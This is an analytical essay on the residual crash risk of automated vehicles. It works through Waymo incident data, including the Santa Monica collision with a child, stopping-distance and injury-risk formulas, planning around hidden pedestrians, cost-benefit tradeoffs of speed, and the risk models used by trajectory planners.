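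Such crashes resemble Goodall's example of the car boxed in at a red light, and two from 2026 come close to it. *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis*, an entry in the public incident register The Machine Record, collects local press reports of the first. On 16 November, two Waymo cars had stopped at an intersection in Phoenix when an oncoming SUV hit one of them at speed. The impact pushed that car into the vehicle behind it and into the second Waymo, which was in the next lane. *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026) reports that one person suffered life-threatening injuries and two others were less badly hurt. The most seriously injured person was the SUV's driver. Police said speed may have contributed and were still investigating.

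The second happened in nearby Scottsdale just before 3 a.m. one day in June. According to Waymo's report to NHTSA, which appears in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, the car was waiting at a red light in a left-turn lane. An SUV came up from behind at high speed, crossed two lanes into the Waymo's lane, swerved right and clipped the Waymo's rear corner. An ambulance took the SUV's driver to hospital with serious injuries.

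There was probably little either Waymo could have done once the SUV was close. In both crashes, the driver who hit the Waymo was harmed most. Counting only harm to an automated car's passengers, or only crashes that the car caused, would miss most of the harm in these two cases.

Still, other drivers run into Waymo's cars 40% less often than into anyone else's, so being hit is not entirely a matter of luck. Waymo's cars may slow down more predictably, or they may drive at times and in places where fewer people run into the car ahead. However, Focal News' *Nearly Half of Police-Reported Waymo Crashes in Metro Phoenix Were Hit-and-Runs* (2026) found that the other driver fled in 43 of 88 crashes in police records covering four years. Experts suggested sudden braking by the Waymo as one possible cause, but Waymo disputes that its cars are more prone to such crashes. The hit-and-run figure cannot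 settle this dispute, because a driver's decision to flee reveals little about how the car in front was braking.

### Removing human errors on paper

Before any fleet had driven far enough to produce a record like this, researchers estimated the remaining risk by taking human drivers' crashes and removing the errors a machine would not make. Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020) did this for the whole United States in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* They used 5,471 crashes that federal investigators examined between 2005 and 2007, all serious enough that someone called an ambulance and at least one vehicle was towed.

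The researchers sorted the drivers' errors into five groups: failing to notice a hazard, misjudging what others would do, planning badly, controlling the vehicle badly, and being incapacitated, for instance by alcohol. They then imagined that every vehicle was automated, with perfect sensors and no malfunctions, but otherwise made the same mistakes as human drivers. These vehicles would prevent any crash that involved an incapacitated driver, and any crash in which the only errors were failures to notice a hazard.

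On these assumptions, automation would prevent only 33% of the crashes: the 23% caused purely by perception errors and the 10% that involved incapacitation. Planning errors contributed to 41% of all crashes, control errors to 23% and prediction errors to 17%. These shares total more than the remaining 67% because many crashes had several causes. Speeding played a part in 23% of crashes, and illegal manoeuvres in 15%.

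Driving Vision News reports that Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a consortium of companies developing automated vehicles, objected to the study and expected automation to prevent many more crashes, including those in which a driver swerves or brakes wrongly. The study's 67% applies to cars that see perfectly but choose their speed and gaps as people do, so the objection does not really contradict it. Waymo designs its cars to follow the speed limit, and its 82% reduction suggests that a fleet without those human preferences can prevent far more than a third of crashes. The comparison is rough because Waymo's cars share city streets with human drivers, while Mueller and colleagues imagined a fully automated fleet on every kind of road.

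The 67% overstates residual risk in one respect, because it includes clumsy steering and other control errors that a machine working as intended would not make. The 41% is more useful here. A driver who speeds because he is late can have good eyesight and a car that works properly. If designers gave an automated vehicle the same preference for arriving early, the resulting crashes would be residual risk that the designers had chosen.

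The sample has weaknesses too. It leaves out crashes between midnight and 6 a.m., so it probably understates drunk driving, and it predates the smartphones that now distract many drivers. It can also be hard to say which error, if any, produced a crash. *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety* (Mueller, 2022) describes a woman who drove round a wet downhill bend at close to the speed limit. Her car lost grip on standing water and hit a utility pole. The investigators gave the lack of tread on her rear tyres as the critical reason, but they also recorded that she was going too fast for the conditions. Either new tyres or a lower speed might have prevented the crash.

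### What better detection would save

Pedestrian deaths seem the most likely to be reduced by better sensors, since so many drivers say afterwards that they never saw the person, but some would remain because a car can detect somebody and still hit her. *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (IIHS, 2020) gives the example of the Uber test vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Better detection would have fixed the software's initial difficulty identifying her at the side of the road, but not its failures after it had identified her, when it did not predict that she would cross and then did not choose the right manoeuvre to avoid her.

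Shetty, Tavafoghi and colleagues raise a similar doubt about crashes in general in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Deployment*. They expect automation to eliminate crashes caused by impaired, distracted or reckless drivers, but think it is unclear how many of the remaining crashes, for which no driver is directly responsible, it could prevent. An example is a sober, attentive driver hitting a child who runs out from behind a parked van.

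Waymo's cars have had seven injury crashes with pedestrians, against 93 expected. This record is now better evidence than any estimate made beforehand, and it shows that a car that constantly monitors the road can avoid the great majority of these crashes. It doesn't show how much detection alone achieves, because the cars also keep to the speed limit, and in some of the seven crashes the sensors may have detected the pedestrians in good time.

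### Replaying fatal crashes

Another approach is to simulate how the software would have driven in past crashes. In *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, all at Waymo, reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from a ten-year period in Chandler, Arizona, where the company ran its taxi service. They then replaced one of the human drivers with a simulated version of Waymo's software.

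In 52 simulations, the software replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and it avoided all 52 crashes. This result follows partly from the design of the test, because replacing that driver also removed the error that started the crash. In one case described in Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021), the original driver was speeding and ran a red light, while the software kept to the speed limit and stopped.

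The other 39 simulations are more informative because the software had to respond to somebody else's mistake. It prevented 82% of these crashes and made another 10% less severe. In 63% of the crashes it prevented, ordinary driving was enough, with no urgent evasive manoeuvre. In the remaining 8%, or about three crashes, another vehicle struck the automated vehicle from behind. Five years later, this kind of crash dominates Waymo's record.

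Waymo's researchers later ran the same software against a model of a sober human driver who is watching the danger, a much harder standard than the average driver. *Collision avoidance effectiveness* used only crashes that the responding car could potentially have avoided, so it left out those in which another vehicle hit that car from behind. This restriction makes sense for comparing reactions, but it excludes much of the residual risk.

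Every simulation of this kind also needs an assumption about what other road users would have done. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes this difficulty in related simulations, which tested whether Waymo's software would have crashed if a human had not taken over. If the simulated car braked where the real one had kept going, the recorded car behind would drive straight through it, though the real driver would have seen the brake lights and slowed down. Waymo therefore had to simulate the following driver too, and according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), it inferred other people's behaviour from a model of normal human conduct. The results will include too few rear-end crashes if the modelled drivers brake sooner than real ones, and too many if they brake later.

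### Why none of these figures is the residual risk

In an unknown number of Waymo's 183 injury crashes, its own software or sensors went wrong. Waymo does not publish who was at fault, which it regards as a legal question. Legal fault would be a poor guide anyway, because a car can misread the road without being legally at fault. *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix* (Christiansen, 2026) reports that in November a Waymo drove through crime scene tape into a blocked intersection, and remote staff had to guide it out. A car that can miss police tape can presumably also make errors that injure people. Removing crashes that involved such errors would lower the 183, and adding crashes that Waymo's cars contributed to without being touched would raise it, but nobody knows which correction is larger.

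Studies that start from human crashes can estimate how many a machine would avoid, but they miss crashes that only a machine would cause. For example, an automated vehicle might confuse the driver behind by stopping for something people ignore, but no human driver in the Chandler sample had done this.

The crash risk that remains when nothing malfunctions depends on how designers program a fleet to drive, so no single figure describes it. Waymo's crash record comes from cars that follow the speed limit on city streets without snow, and a slower fleet would have had a different record.

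## Choosing a speed

A faster car needs more room to stop and hits harder if it runs out of room. Designers can lower a fleet's speed with a small change to the software, but this delays passengers and the traffic behind them. Designers therefore have to decide how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth.

### Stopping distance and impact speed

Suppose a car is travelling at speed v when a pedestrian comes into view. For a short delay t, while the software detects her and the brakes engage, the car keeps its speed and covers a distance vt. It then brakes at a steady rate a. Its speed falls evenly to zero over v/a seconds, averaging v/2, so it covers another v²/(2a). The stopping distance is the sum:

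d = vt + v²/(2a)

Doubling the speed doubles the first part and quadruples the second.

If the pedestrian is only a distance D away and D is less than d, the car hits her at speed u:

u = √(v² − 2a(D − vt))

The inner bracket is the distance left for braking after the delay. If the delay uses up all of D, the car hits her at full speed.

Each metre of braking reduces the square of a car's speed by the same amount, so the car loses most of its speed near the end of the stop. Under hard braking on a dry road (7 m/s²), a car travelling at 25 mph loses about 1.4 mph in the first metre and more than 8 mph in the last. A car that still needs half a metre to stop when it reaches the pedestrian can therefore hit them at 6 mph.

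### How injury rises with impact speed

Brian Tefft of the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety produced the standard American estimates in *Impact speed and a pedestrian's risk of severe injury or death* (2013). He used data on 422 pedestrians aged 15 or over who were hit by cars and light trucks between 1994 and 1998. The sample had too many severe cases, because crashes that hurt nobody badly are easily missed. This makes any given speed look deadlier than it is, so he reweighted the sample to correct for it.

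| Average risk | Impact speed for severe injury | Impact speed for death |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 mph | 23 mph |
| 25% | 23 mph | 32 mph |
| 50% | 31 mph | 42 mph |
| 75% | 39 mph | 50 mph |
| 90% | 46 mph | 58 mph |

Hussain, Feng and colleagues (2019) pooled studies from several countries and found a slightly steeper curve. The risk of death was 5% at 30 km/h (19 mph), 10% at 37 km/h (23 mph) and 50% at 59 km/h (37 mph). Each extra kilometre per hour raised the odds of death by about 11%.

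The two estimates agree closely at city speeds, but neither applies well to every victim. Tefft found that a 70-year-old hit at 25 mph faces about the same risk as a 30-year-old hit at 35 mph. His sample contained no young children, and the vehicles in it predate the spread of tall SUVs and pickups. IIHS researchers have since found that tall front ends worsen the effect of speed.

### The Santa Monica collision

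On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The fullest account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. At about 8:30 in the morning the car dropped off a passenger in front of the school, turned left and drove on with nobody inside. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV ahead. The Waymo was doing 17 mph in a school zone with a 25 mph limit. It braked but hit her near its front right headlight, and she fell. She then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

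Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) adds that the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* reports that the company maintains its vehicle performed exactly as planned. If so, there was nothing to repair, and the collision is an unusually clear case of residual risk.

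The formulas above can be used to estimate roughly what would have happened at other speeds. The estimates are only illustrative, because Waymo has published neither the car's delay nor its braking rate. If the delay was 0.2 seconds and the car braked at 7 m/s², a car doing 17 mph (7.6 m/s) would have covered 1.5 metres during the delay and 3.6 metres while slowing to 6 mph, so about 5.1 metres were available. From 16 mph, the car would have stopped just before reaching her. From 25 mph, the legal limit, it would have hit her at about 20 mph, a speed at which an adult's risk of severe injury is roughly one in five on Tefft's curve.

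A car doing 16 mph still stops under either of two changes to the assumed values. With a delay of half a second, the available distance is 7.4 metres, and with braking at 9 m/s², it is 4.3 metres. The calculation assumes that the girl would have appeared at the same distance ahead of a slower car. But a slower car would have arrived later, and she might already have crossed, or she might have run out when it was closer.

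### Fast reactions and early caution

Waymo also said that a fully attentive human driver "in this same situation" would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. The figure comes from NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"), the model of a sober, watchful driver that Waymo used in its simulations of past crashes.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that Waymo sets the modelled driver's response time by fitting a statistical distribution to the response times of human drivers who had their eyes on the road when a conflict arose. Shifting the intercept of the fitted model makes the modelled driver quicker or slower, much like choosing a different percentile of the population. Waymo uses a smaller intercept, and so a quicker driver, for conflicts with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users than for conflicts with vehicles. Once the driver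 responds, the braking increases at a constant rate to a maximum, according to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey of such models. The modelled driver can also swerve.

The simple formula gives a delay of about 0.5 seconds, including the time the brakes take to build up, for a driver who started at 17 mph and hit the girl at 14 mph. That is only 0.3 seconds longer than the delay assumed for the Waymo. The table applies both delays to the same 5.1 metres.

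| Speed when the girl appears | Impact speed with a 0.2 s delay | Impact speed with a 0.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | stops 0.6 m short | 10 mph |
| 16 mph | just stops | 12 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 20 mph | 13 mph | 19 mph |
| 25 mph | 20 mph | 25 mph |

Waymo's comparison uses the 17 mph row, where the automated car does have an advantage. But a human with the longer delay, approaching at 13.5 mph, would also have hit the girl at about 6 mph, and below about 12.5 mph would have missed her. Driving 3.5 mph slower would therefore have made up for the whole difference in reaction time.

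Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated vehicle safety, makes this criticism. He told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. He thinks a careful, competent driver would have slowed amid the chaos of school drop-off or taken another route. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman adds that calling a crash unavoidable can "ring hollow" if such a driver would have responded to the risk in advance. The NIEON model cannot show whether a driver would have done so, because it starts when the conflict begins and uses the speed the car was already traveling.

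NHTSA (2026), which opened its investigation five days after the crash, is also examining whether the car approached with "appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. The agency noted a crossing guard in the vicinity and several double-parked vehicles. In its summary, the girl ran from behind a double-parked SUV, whereas the NTSB, working from video, describes the queue at the stop sign. The child is hidden in both accounts, but a line of cars outside a school at drop-off time is a stronger warning that a door may open than a single parked SUV.

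In Waymo's defence, 17 mph was 8 mph below the limit. Billy Riggs, who directs a research programme on automated vehicles at the University of San Francisco, says in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymo's cars follow the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones. He adds that a faster car would have hurt the girl far more. The second column of the table supports him. Whether 17 mph was cautious enough depends on whether the car is held to the standard of an ordinary driver or a careful one.

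The collision happened about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15 mph zone. Newton (2026), in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, infers that the car had probably been speeding moments earlier, but that doesn't follow. If the car was 5.1 metres from the point of impact when the girl appeared, it had travelled about 7 metres since leaving the zone. It could have left the zone at exactly 15 mph and reached 17 mph over that distance by accelerating gently, at 0.9 m/s². The car's speed log would settle the question.

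Neither federal investigation has produced a published answer yet. The NTSB issued a preliminary account in March 2026 and had not named a probable cause as of September. NHTSA does not appear to have closed its investigation or moved it to the next stage. It sent Waymo detailed questions about how the cars identify school zones and recognise groups of children, and what path each car had planned. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes the questions but not the answers.

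### Planning for a person the car cannot detect

At 16 mph the car would have stopped in time for a child who appeared 5.1 metres ahead, but not for one who appeared at 3 metres. A planner therefore needs a way to choose a speed before it can determine whether anyone is behind the occlusion or where they will emerge.

The most cautious way is to assume that somebody is. Setting the stopping distance equal to D, the distance at which a hidden person could first enter the car's path, gives the highest speed from which the car can always stop:

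v = √(a²t² + 2aD) − at

With the same delay and braking as before, this comes to about 23 mph for 10 metres, 9 mph for 2 metres and just under 6 mph for 1 metre. American courts apply a similar doctrine to human drivers, which Goodall (2017), in *Risk Management*, describes as a duty to be able to stop within one's range of vision. But a child can step out from any gap in a row of parked cars, including the one the vehicle has almost reached. A vehicle that applied the rule to every gap would drive down most city streets at walking pace, a mild form of the freezing robot problem.

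*Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2021) makes this kind of planning more practical. The software places possible road users in the hidden areas and calculates everywhere they could go within the traffic rules. Excluding behaviour that breaks the rules keeps these areas small enough for the vehicle to keep moving. But the guarantee then covers only people who behave as the rules assume, and a nine-year-old dashing out of a queue may not.

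The alternative is to estimate how likely it is that somebody is there. Sarah Thornton, working with the Stanford engineer Chris Gerdes, developed this approach for a pedestrian crossing partly hidden by a parked vehicle. In *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (2018), she made the car's approach speed depend on its uncertainty about the crossing. The method treats driving as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard way to model a series of decisions by an agent that cannot observe everything relevant.

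*A Hybrid Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2019), which compares another controller with Thornton's, sets out the parts of her model. Its state includes the car's speed, its last acceleration command, whether a pedestrian is in the crossing, and whether she is walking, stopped or distracted. At each step the planner earns a reward:

r = g(legality) + g(safety) + g(efficiency) + g(smoothness)

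The first two terms reward stopping when a pedestrian is in the crossing, the third rewards speed when nobody is, and the last penalises abrupt changes in acceleration. From these rewards the software computes a score Q(x, a) for taking action a in state x. It doesn't know the true state, so it picks the action with the highest average score,

Σ b(x) × Q(x, a)

where b(x) is its estimate of the probability that x is the true state.

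Suppose, using invented numbers, that if a pedestrian is in the crossing, braking scores −1 and keeping speed scores −100. If nobody is there, braking scores −5 for the wasted time and keeping speed scores 0. The car will then brake whenever it estimates the chance of a pedestrian at above about 5%. If the designers raised the penalty for wasted time from 5 to 20, it would brake only above about 17%. Better sensors would improve its estimate of that chance, but they could not show which penalty is right.

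Thornton, Gerdes and three colleagues addressed that problem in *Value sensitive design for autonomous vehicle motion planning* (2018). Value sensitive design is a method for tracing engineering specifications back to the human values they serve, which in this case included safety, legality and mobility. Designers must state which value each term in the reward represents and revise the terms after seeing how the car behaves. The method doesn't supply the weights, so people who agree on the values can still disagree about the 5 and the 100.

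Thornton's planner is also limited by its use of QMDP, a shortcut that speeds up computation by scoring each action as if all uncertainty will vanish at the next step. The scores therefore leave out the value of any information an action would reveal. When a van blocks the view, the planner will slow down only because of what might already be behind it, and not to get a better look, which is often part of a human driver's reason for slowing.

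Later planners have mostly tried to avoid needless braking. *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions* (2019) combines a similar probabilistic planner with automatic emergency braking, which intervenes only as a last resort. In *Overcoming Blind Spots*, Moller, Trauth and Betz (2024) add imaginary pedestrians to the scene, predict their movements, and check the car's possible trajectories against those predictions. The car can then keep its speed where a hidden person could not reach its path in time.

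The probabilistic planners depend on good estimates of where people are likely to be. Thornton's pedestrian is at a marked crossing, where any driver would expect one. The girl in Santa Monica crossed mid-block, and software that looked for pedestrians only at crossings would have put the chance of meeting her close to zero. The school, the hour and the queue of cars should all have raised that estimate.

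### Putting a price on delay

A planner that rewards both safety and speed trades one against the other at some rate, even if nobody wrote that rate down. Governments set such a rate openly when they decide which road improvements to pay for. The value of a statistical life is the amount they will spend on many small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. Goodall explains that the American figure comes from the extra wages workers accept for more dangerous jobs. His 2017 slides list $9.6 million for a statistical life and $14.10 for an hour of local travel. By 2024 the US Department of Transportation had raised the value of a statistical life to $13.7 million, and it valued an hour of ordinary travel at roughly $20.

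With either pair of figures, one statistical life is worth about 680,000 hours (78 years) of delay. The ratio has held steady because both values rise with incomes.

Consider a car with one passenger on a 100-metre stretch of road beside a school. Slowing from v₁ to v₂ is worthwhile if

Δp × S > w × L × (1/v₂ − 1/v₁)

Here Δp is the reduction in the chance of a death on each pass, S is the value of a statistical life, w is the value of the passenger's time and L is the length of the stretch. Slowing from 25 to 15 mph takes an extra six seconds, worth about 3.3 cents. With S at $13.7 million, the slower speed is worth the delay if it prevents at least one death in about 410 million passes.

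In the Santa Monica illustration, a car doing 25 mph hits the child at about 20 mph, where Hussain and colleagues' figures suggest a risk of death of about 7%. A car doing 15 mph stops in time. On these numbers, 15 mph is the better choice if a child runs out at that distance more than once in 29 million passes. Counting injuries would strengthen the case for 15 mph, since the department values even a minor injury at 0.3% of a statistical life, or about $41,000.

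Nobody outside Waymo can say how often children run out in front of its cars. NHTSA asked the company how many times each vehicle had driven through a school zone, which is one of the two numbers needed for an estimate. But once in 29 million is so rare that children very probably run out more often than that on a street full of them at drop-off time. In Santa Monica the car was empty, so slowing down would have delayed only its next customer and any traffic behind.

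At the same prices, slowing down everywhere is much harder to justify. Waymo's fleet drives about four million miles a week. If its average speed fell from 20 to 19 mph (both invented figures), its trips would take about 10,500 more hours each week. With one passenger in every car, the delay would add up to the value of a statistical life in about 65 weeks. At that mileage, Waymo's record implies about three crashes involving death or serious injury every 68 weeks, and slower driving would not prevent those in which another driver hits a stationary Waymo. A general slowdown might therefore fail a cost-benefit test that slowing near schools passes easily.

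Goodall lists several problems with this kind of cost-benefit analysis: it averages costs and benefits across a population, suits large, slow decisions better than quick ones, and often horrifies the public. For driving, the averaging is the most serious problem. A worker who takes a dangerous job agrees to the risk and collects the higher wage, but the child outside the school gets nothing in return for the six seconds the passenger saves. The calculation shows only that, on average, the passenger gains more than the child loses, and many people think one person's larger gain cannot justify a risk to another.

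Official figures derive the value of time from income, so a designer who applied the method to each passenger separately would have the car drive faster past a school when its passenger was rich. The designer could avoid this by using one average for everyone, as governments usually do with the value of a life, but would then no longer be setting the price purely by what the people affected would pay.

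Some philosophers raise another objection, that no number of unnoticeable delays, such as six seconds each, can outweigh a death. Taken strictly, this view would rule out almost all fast driving, because every increase in speed adds a small risk of death to save a little time. Most people accept that trade at some speed, so the objection is more convincing as a reason to distrust the calculation when the time saved is trivial and the possible victim is a child.

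A company that chooses 17 mph over 15 accepts some added risk to save time, even if it refuses to calculate the tradeoff. Someone who knew the probabilities could work out how much risk the company accepted for each minute saved. Writing that figure down lets other people argue with it.

### The posted limit and the flow of traffic

Most designers start from the speed limit rather than from a price. The limit sets the car's top speed, and the planner decides when to go slower. But human drivers often exceed the limit, so a car that obeys it may be the slowest on the road. According to Goodall's slides, Google acknowledged in the early years of its project, which later became Waymo, that its cars sometimes broke the limit. Google argued that matching the speed of surrounding traffic is safer, and Goodall notes that some research supports this.

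The best-known evidence for driving close to the average speed is a 1964 study of American rural highways by David Solomon, who found that both slower and faster drivers crashed more. Later researchers pointed out that many of his slow vehicles were turning or joining the road, so the manoeuvre may have put them in danger rather than the low speed. In Adelaide in the 1990s, Kloeden and colleagues studied urban roads with a 60 km/h limit and found no added risk for slower drivers. Above the limit, the risk of a crash that injured someone roughly doubled with every additional 5 km/h.

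So the argument for matching traffic is weak in cities, and it also omits that matching traffic transfers risk from people in vehicles to people on foot. Suppose the limit is 25 mph and everyone else is doing 35. Keeping up prevents some risky overtaking, which protects the car's passenger and the drivers behind. But at a distance where a car doing 25 mph would only just stop in time for a pedestrian, a car doing 35 would hit her at about 26 mph, with a risk of death above 10%. Google's defence makes more sense on motorways, where there are hardly any pedestrians.

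The case for exceeding the limit is even weaker near a school. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA (2026) began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis have broken posted limits in active school zones. The agency estimates that the petition covers 1,000 vehicles, all Model Y cars or Cybercabs from the 2026 model year. The evidence so far is limited. The petitioner supplied links to three social media videos, and NHTSA lists four incidents, with no crashes or injuries.

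Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) reports that the agency has not yet decided whether to investigate and that Tesla did not immediately comment. Lambert's *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (2026) says the decision is due by around 21 January 2027, and that videos from the launch of Tesla's service in June 2025 already showed cars going over the limit.

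At these speeds, a few miles per hour can determine whether a car stops in time. With the 5.1 metres available in Santa Monica, a car keeping to a 15 mph limit stops with about half a metre to spare, while one travelling at 20 mph hits the child at 13 mph.

If NHTSA does investigate, it will need to find out why the cars were speeding, assuming they were. They may have missed a sign or failed to detect that the school zone was active, which would be a sensing or mapping fault that an engineer can correct. But if Tesla's software recognised the limit and exceeded it to keep up with other traffic, it was working as designed, and Tesla had chosen to put children at risk to save its passengers a few seconds.

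## Estimating the risk of a manoeuvre

The risk figures used so far for passing a cyclist or driving past a school were invented or borrowed from averages. A trajectory planner, the software that compares possible trajectories and picks one, has to calculate such figures for the street ahead many times a second. It lists the trajectories the car could take, predicts where everyone else will go, estimates the chance of a collision on each trajectory and how badly each collision would hurt the people involved, and combines the results.

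### Trajectories and predictions

*Enhancing Pedestrian Safety Through Automated Emergency Steering* (Tolksdorf, Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) describes a test car that estimates and compares the risks of different manoeuvres. When its software predicts that the car will hit a pedestrian on its current course, it generates a set of emergency manoeuvres, some that brake and others that swerve by different amounts and at different moments. The car then takes the option with the lowest estimated risk, which may be its current course.

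This car's software considers only swerves that stay within the lane, in line with regulation, and are gentle enough for a human to take back control. It therefore can't choose a wider swerve, even when one might be safer. The software also estimates risk only once it has predicted a collision, so it ignores the small risks of ordinary driving, such as the risk of passing close to a cyclist. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that estimates the risk to every road user on every trajectory it considers, in ordinary driving as well as in emergencies.

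The planner next needs a forecast of what other people will do. *TrajFusionNet+* (Landry and Akhloufi, 2026) presents one of the most accurate models for pedestrians. The model uses about half a second of video to predict whether a pedestrian will start to cross between one and two seconds later. On recordings made in clear weather in Toronto, it identified 88% of the people who crossed, and 86% of those it flagged did cross. On recordings from North America and Europe in mixed weather, these figures were 82% and 65%.

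Those results come from two versions of the model, each trained and tested on a different set of recordings. A single version trained on both sets, without data on the car's speed, caught only 74% of crossers in Toronto and 62% in the other set. The missing speed data explains part of the drop, but Landry and Akhloufi suspect that such models are also fitted too closely to one set of recordings. A one-second warning also leaves little margin for stopping. With the braking assumed for the Santa Monica collision, a car travelling at 25 mph needs about 11 metres to stop, which is the distance it covers in one second.

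A planner also needs a probability, not just a yes or no. Ashayer, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion*, built a model that provides one. When the model abstained on the 20% of cases least like its training data, its accuracy rose by at most 0.4 percentage points, so its mistakes must have been spread almost evenly between familiar and unfamiliar cases.

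### Collision probability and the limits of perfect sensing

To turn a forecast into a collision probability, the software in the test car draws many possible positions for the pedestrian and counts how often she would overlap the car. If 30 draws in 1,000 overlap, the probability is 3%. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, replace the random draws with an integral that includes severity:

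R = ∫ s(z) p(z) dz

Here z is the other road user's position, heading and speed, p(z) is how likely that combination is, and s(z) is the severity of the resulting collision. The integral covers every combination in which that road user and the automated vehicle overlap. To compute it quickly, the method approximates each vehicle with a row of circles that covers slightly more area than the vehicle, so the collision probability errs on the high side. The circles also make it possible to rate a front-to-door collision as more severe than a front-to-rear one.

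Perfect sensing would remove only some of the uncertainty in p. In Goodall's example of the pedestrian on the pavement, the 90% chance that she is there and the 70% chance that she will run out combine to give a 63% chance that she runs out. If a perfect sensor confirmed that she was there, the chance would rise to 70%. Sensing could not settle whether she would run out, because a car observes only other people's current actions, as Shetty (2023) notes in a set of slides. Uncertainty would also remain about people hidden from the car's sensors and about the injury that a given collision would cause.

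*CoSel* (2026) compares predicted risks with outcomes on simulated streets, where a car kept a constant speed and other road users followed recorded movements. With only the car's own sensors, 7.1% of the trajectories rated as zero risk ended in a collision. Adding roadside sensors cut this to 2.9%, and adding other vehicles' shared plans cut it to 2.4%. Most of the missed risk therefore came from gaps in what the car could detect. Nobody braked or swerved to avoid a collision, so the percentages are far higher than real crash rates.

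### How hard each person is hit

Geisslinger and colleagues base their estimate of harm on the change in velocity that each party undergoes in the impact. When road user A collides with road user B, A's change is

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions of travel. The square root is the speed at which the two come together. The fraction in front divides that speed between them, and the lighter party gets the larger part.

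Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 15 m/s runs into the back of a cyclist travelling at 5 m/s, who weighs 90 kg with her bicycle. Their closing speed is 10 m/s. The cyclist's velocity changes by 1,500/1,590 × 10, or 9.4 m/s, and the car's by only 0.6 m/s.

A logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S, then converts the change in velocity into harm between 0 and 1:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

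H is the probability of a serious injury or worse. Geisslinger and colleagues estimated the coefficients from a US government sample of crashes, with one curve for people inside vehicles and another for people without a protective shell. c_area adjusts for the part of the vehicle that takes the impact. With invented values of 5 for c₀, 0.4 for c₁ and 0 for c_area, H is 0.23 for the cyclist and below 0.01 for the car occupant. If they collided at 20 m/s instead, H would rise to 0.93 for the cyclist.

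The test car uses a cruder measure based on the difference between the car's kinetic energy and the pedestrian's. That gives one number for the whole collision, which is enough to choose an emergency manoeuvre but does not show who would be hurt.

Tolksdorf and colleagues, who study risk from different road users' points of view, object that Geisslinger's planner ignores differences between the parties in both severity and uncertainty. The objection about severity seems wrong, since the formula gives the cyclist a change in velocity of 9.4 m/s and the car 0.6 m/s. The objection about uncertainty is fair, because the planner relies on the automated car's own predictions, and a driver with the car in her blind spot may not know where it is going.

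### The traits left out

The harm model excludes age, gender and quality-of-life measures. Geisslinger and colleagues say this follows the requirements of ethics committees and the law in many countries. They also leave out property damage and take no position on whether death is always worse than a lifelong disability.

Leaving out personal traits makes the estimates less accurate. Goodall cites research in which drunk people were twice as likely to die in a crash as sober ones, and women 28% more likely than men. But a planner that used those figures to minimise deaths would tend to steer towards sober men, which is unfair in the same way as always hitting the motorcyclist who wears a helmet.

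An excluded trait, such as income, can also affect who bears the risk if it correlates with a trait in the formula. Mass is in the formula because it affects injuries, but heavier cars tend to cost more. Goodall describes a car that leaves extra room behind heavy vehicles because they do more damage. Over time, more of its crashes would involve small, cheap cars, whose owners may have lower incomes.

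Age raises a different problem because it helps predict movement as well as injury. A planner that assigns a higher probability to a child running into the road will slow down for her, which few people would call discrimination. Designers can therefore leave age out of the harm estimate and still use it in the forecast of movement.

### Adding up the risks

Suppose a pedestrian is close to the car's path for two seconds, the planner checks 20 moments in that time, and the chance of a collision at each moment is 0.1%. The total risk is about 2% if the 20 chances are independent, but still 0.1% if she will either be in the way throughout or not at all.

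The test car adds up the risk at every moment of a trajectory, while Geisslinger and colleagues take the highest single value. Adding can count the same danger many times, and checking 40 moments instead of 20 would double the total even though nothing on the road had changed. Taking the highest value understates the risk from someone who might step out at any of several moments. Either method may still rank trajectories correctly, but the error matters more when a planner compares the result with a fixed limit.

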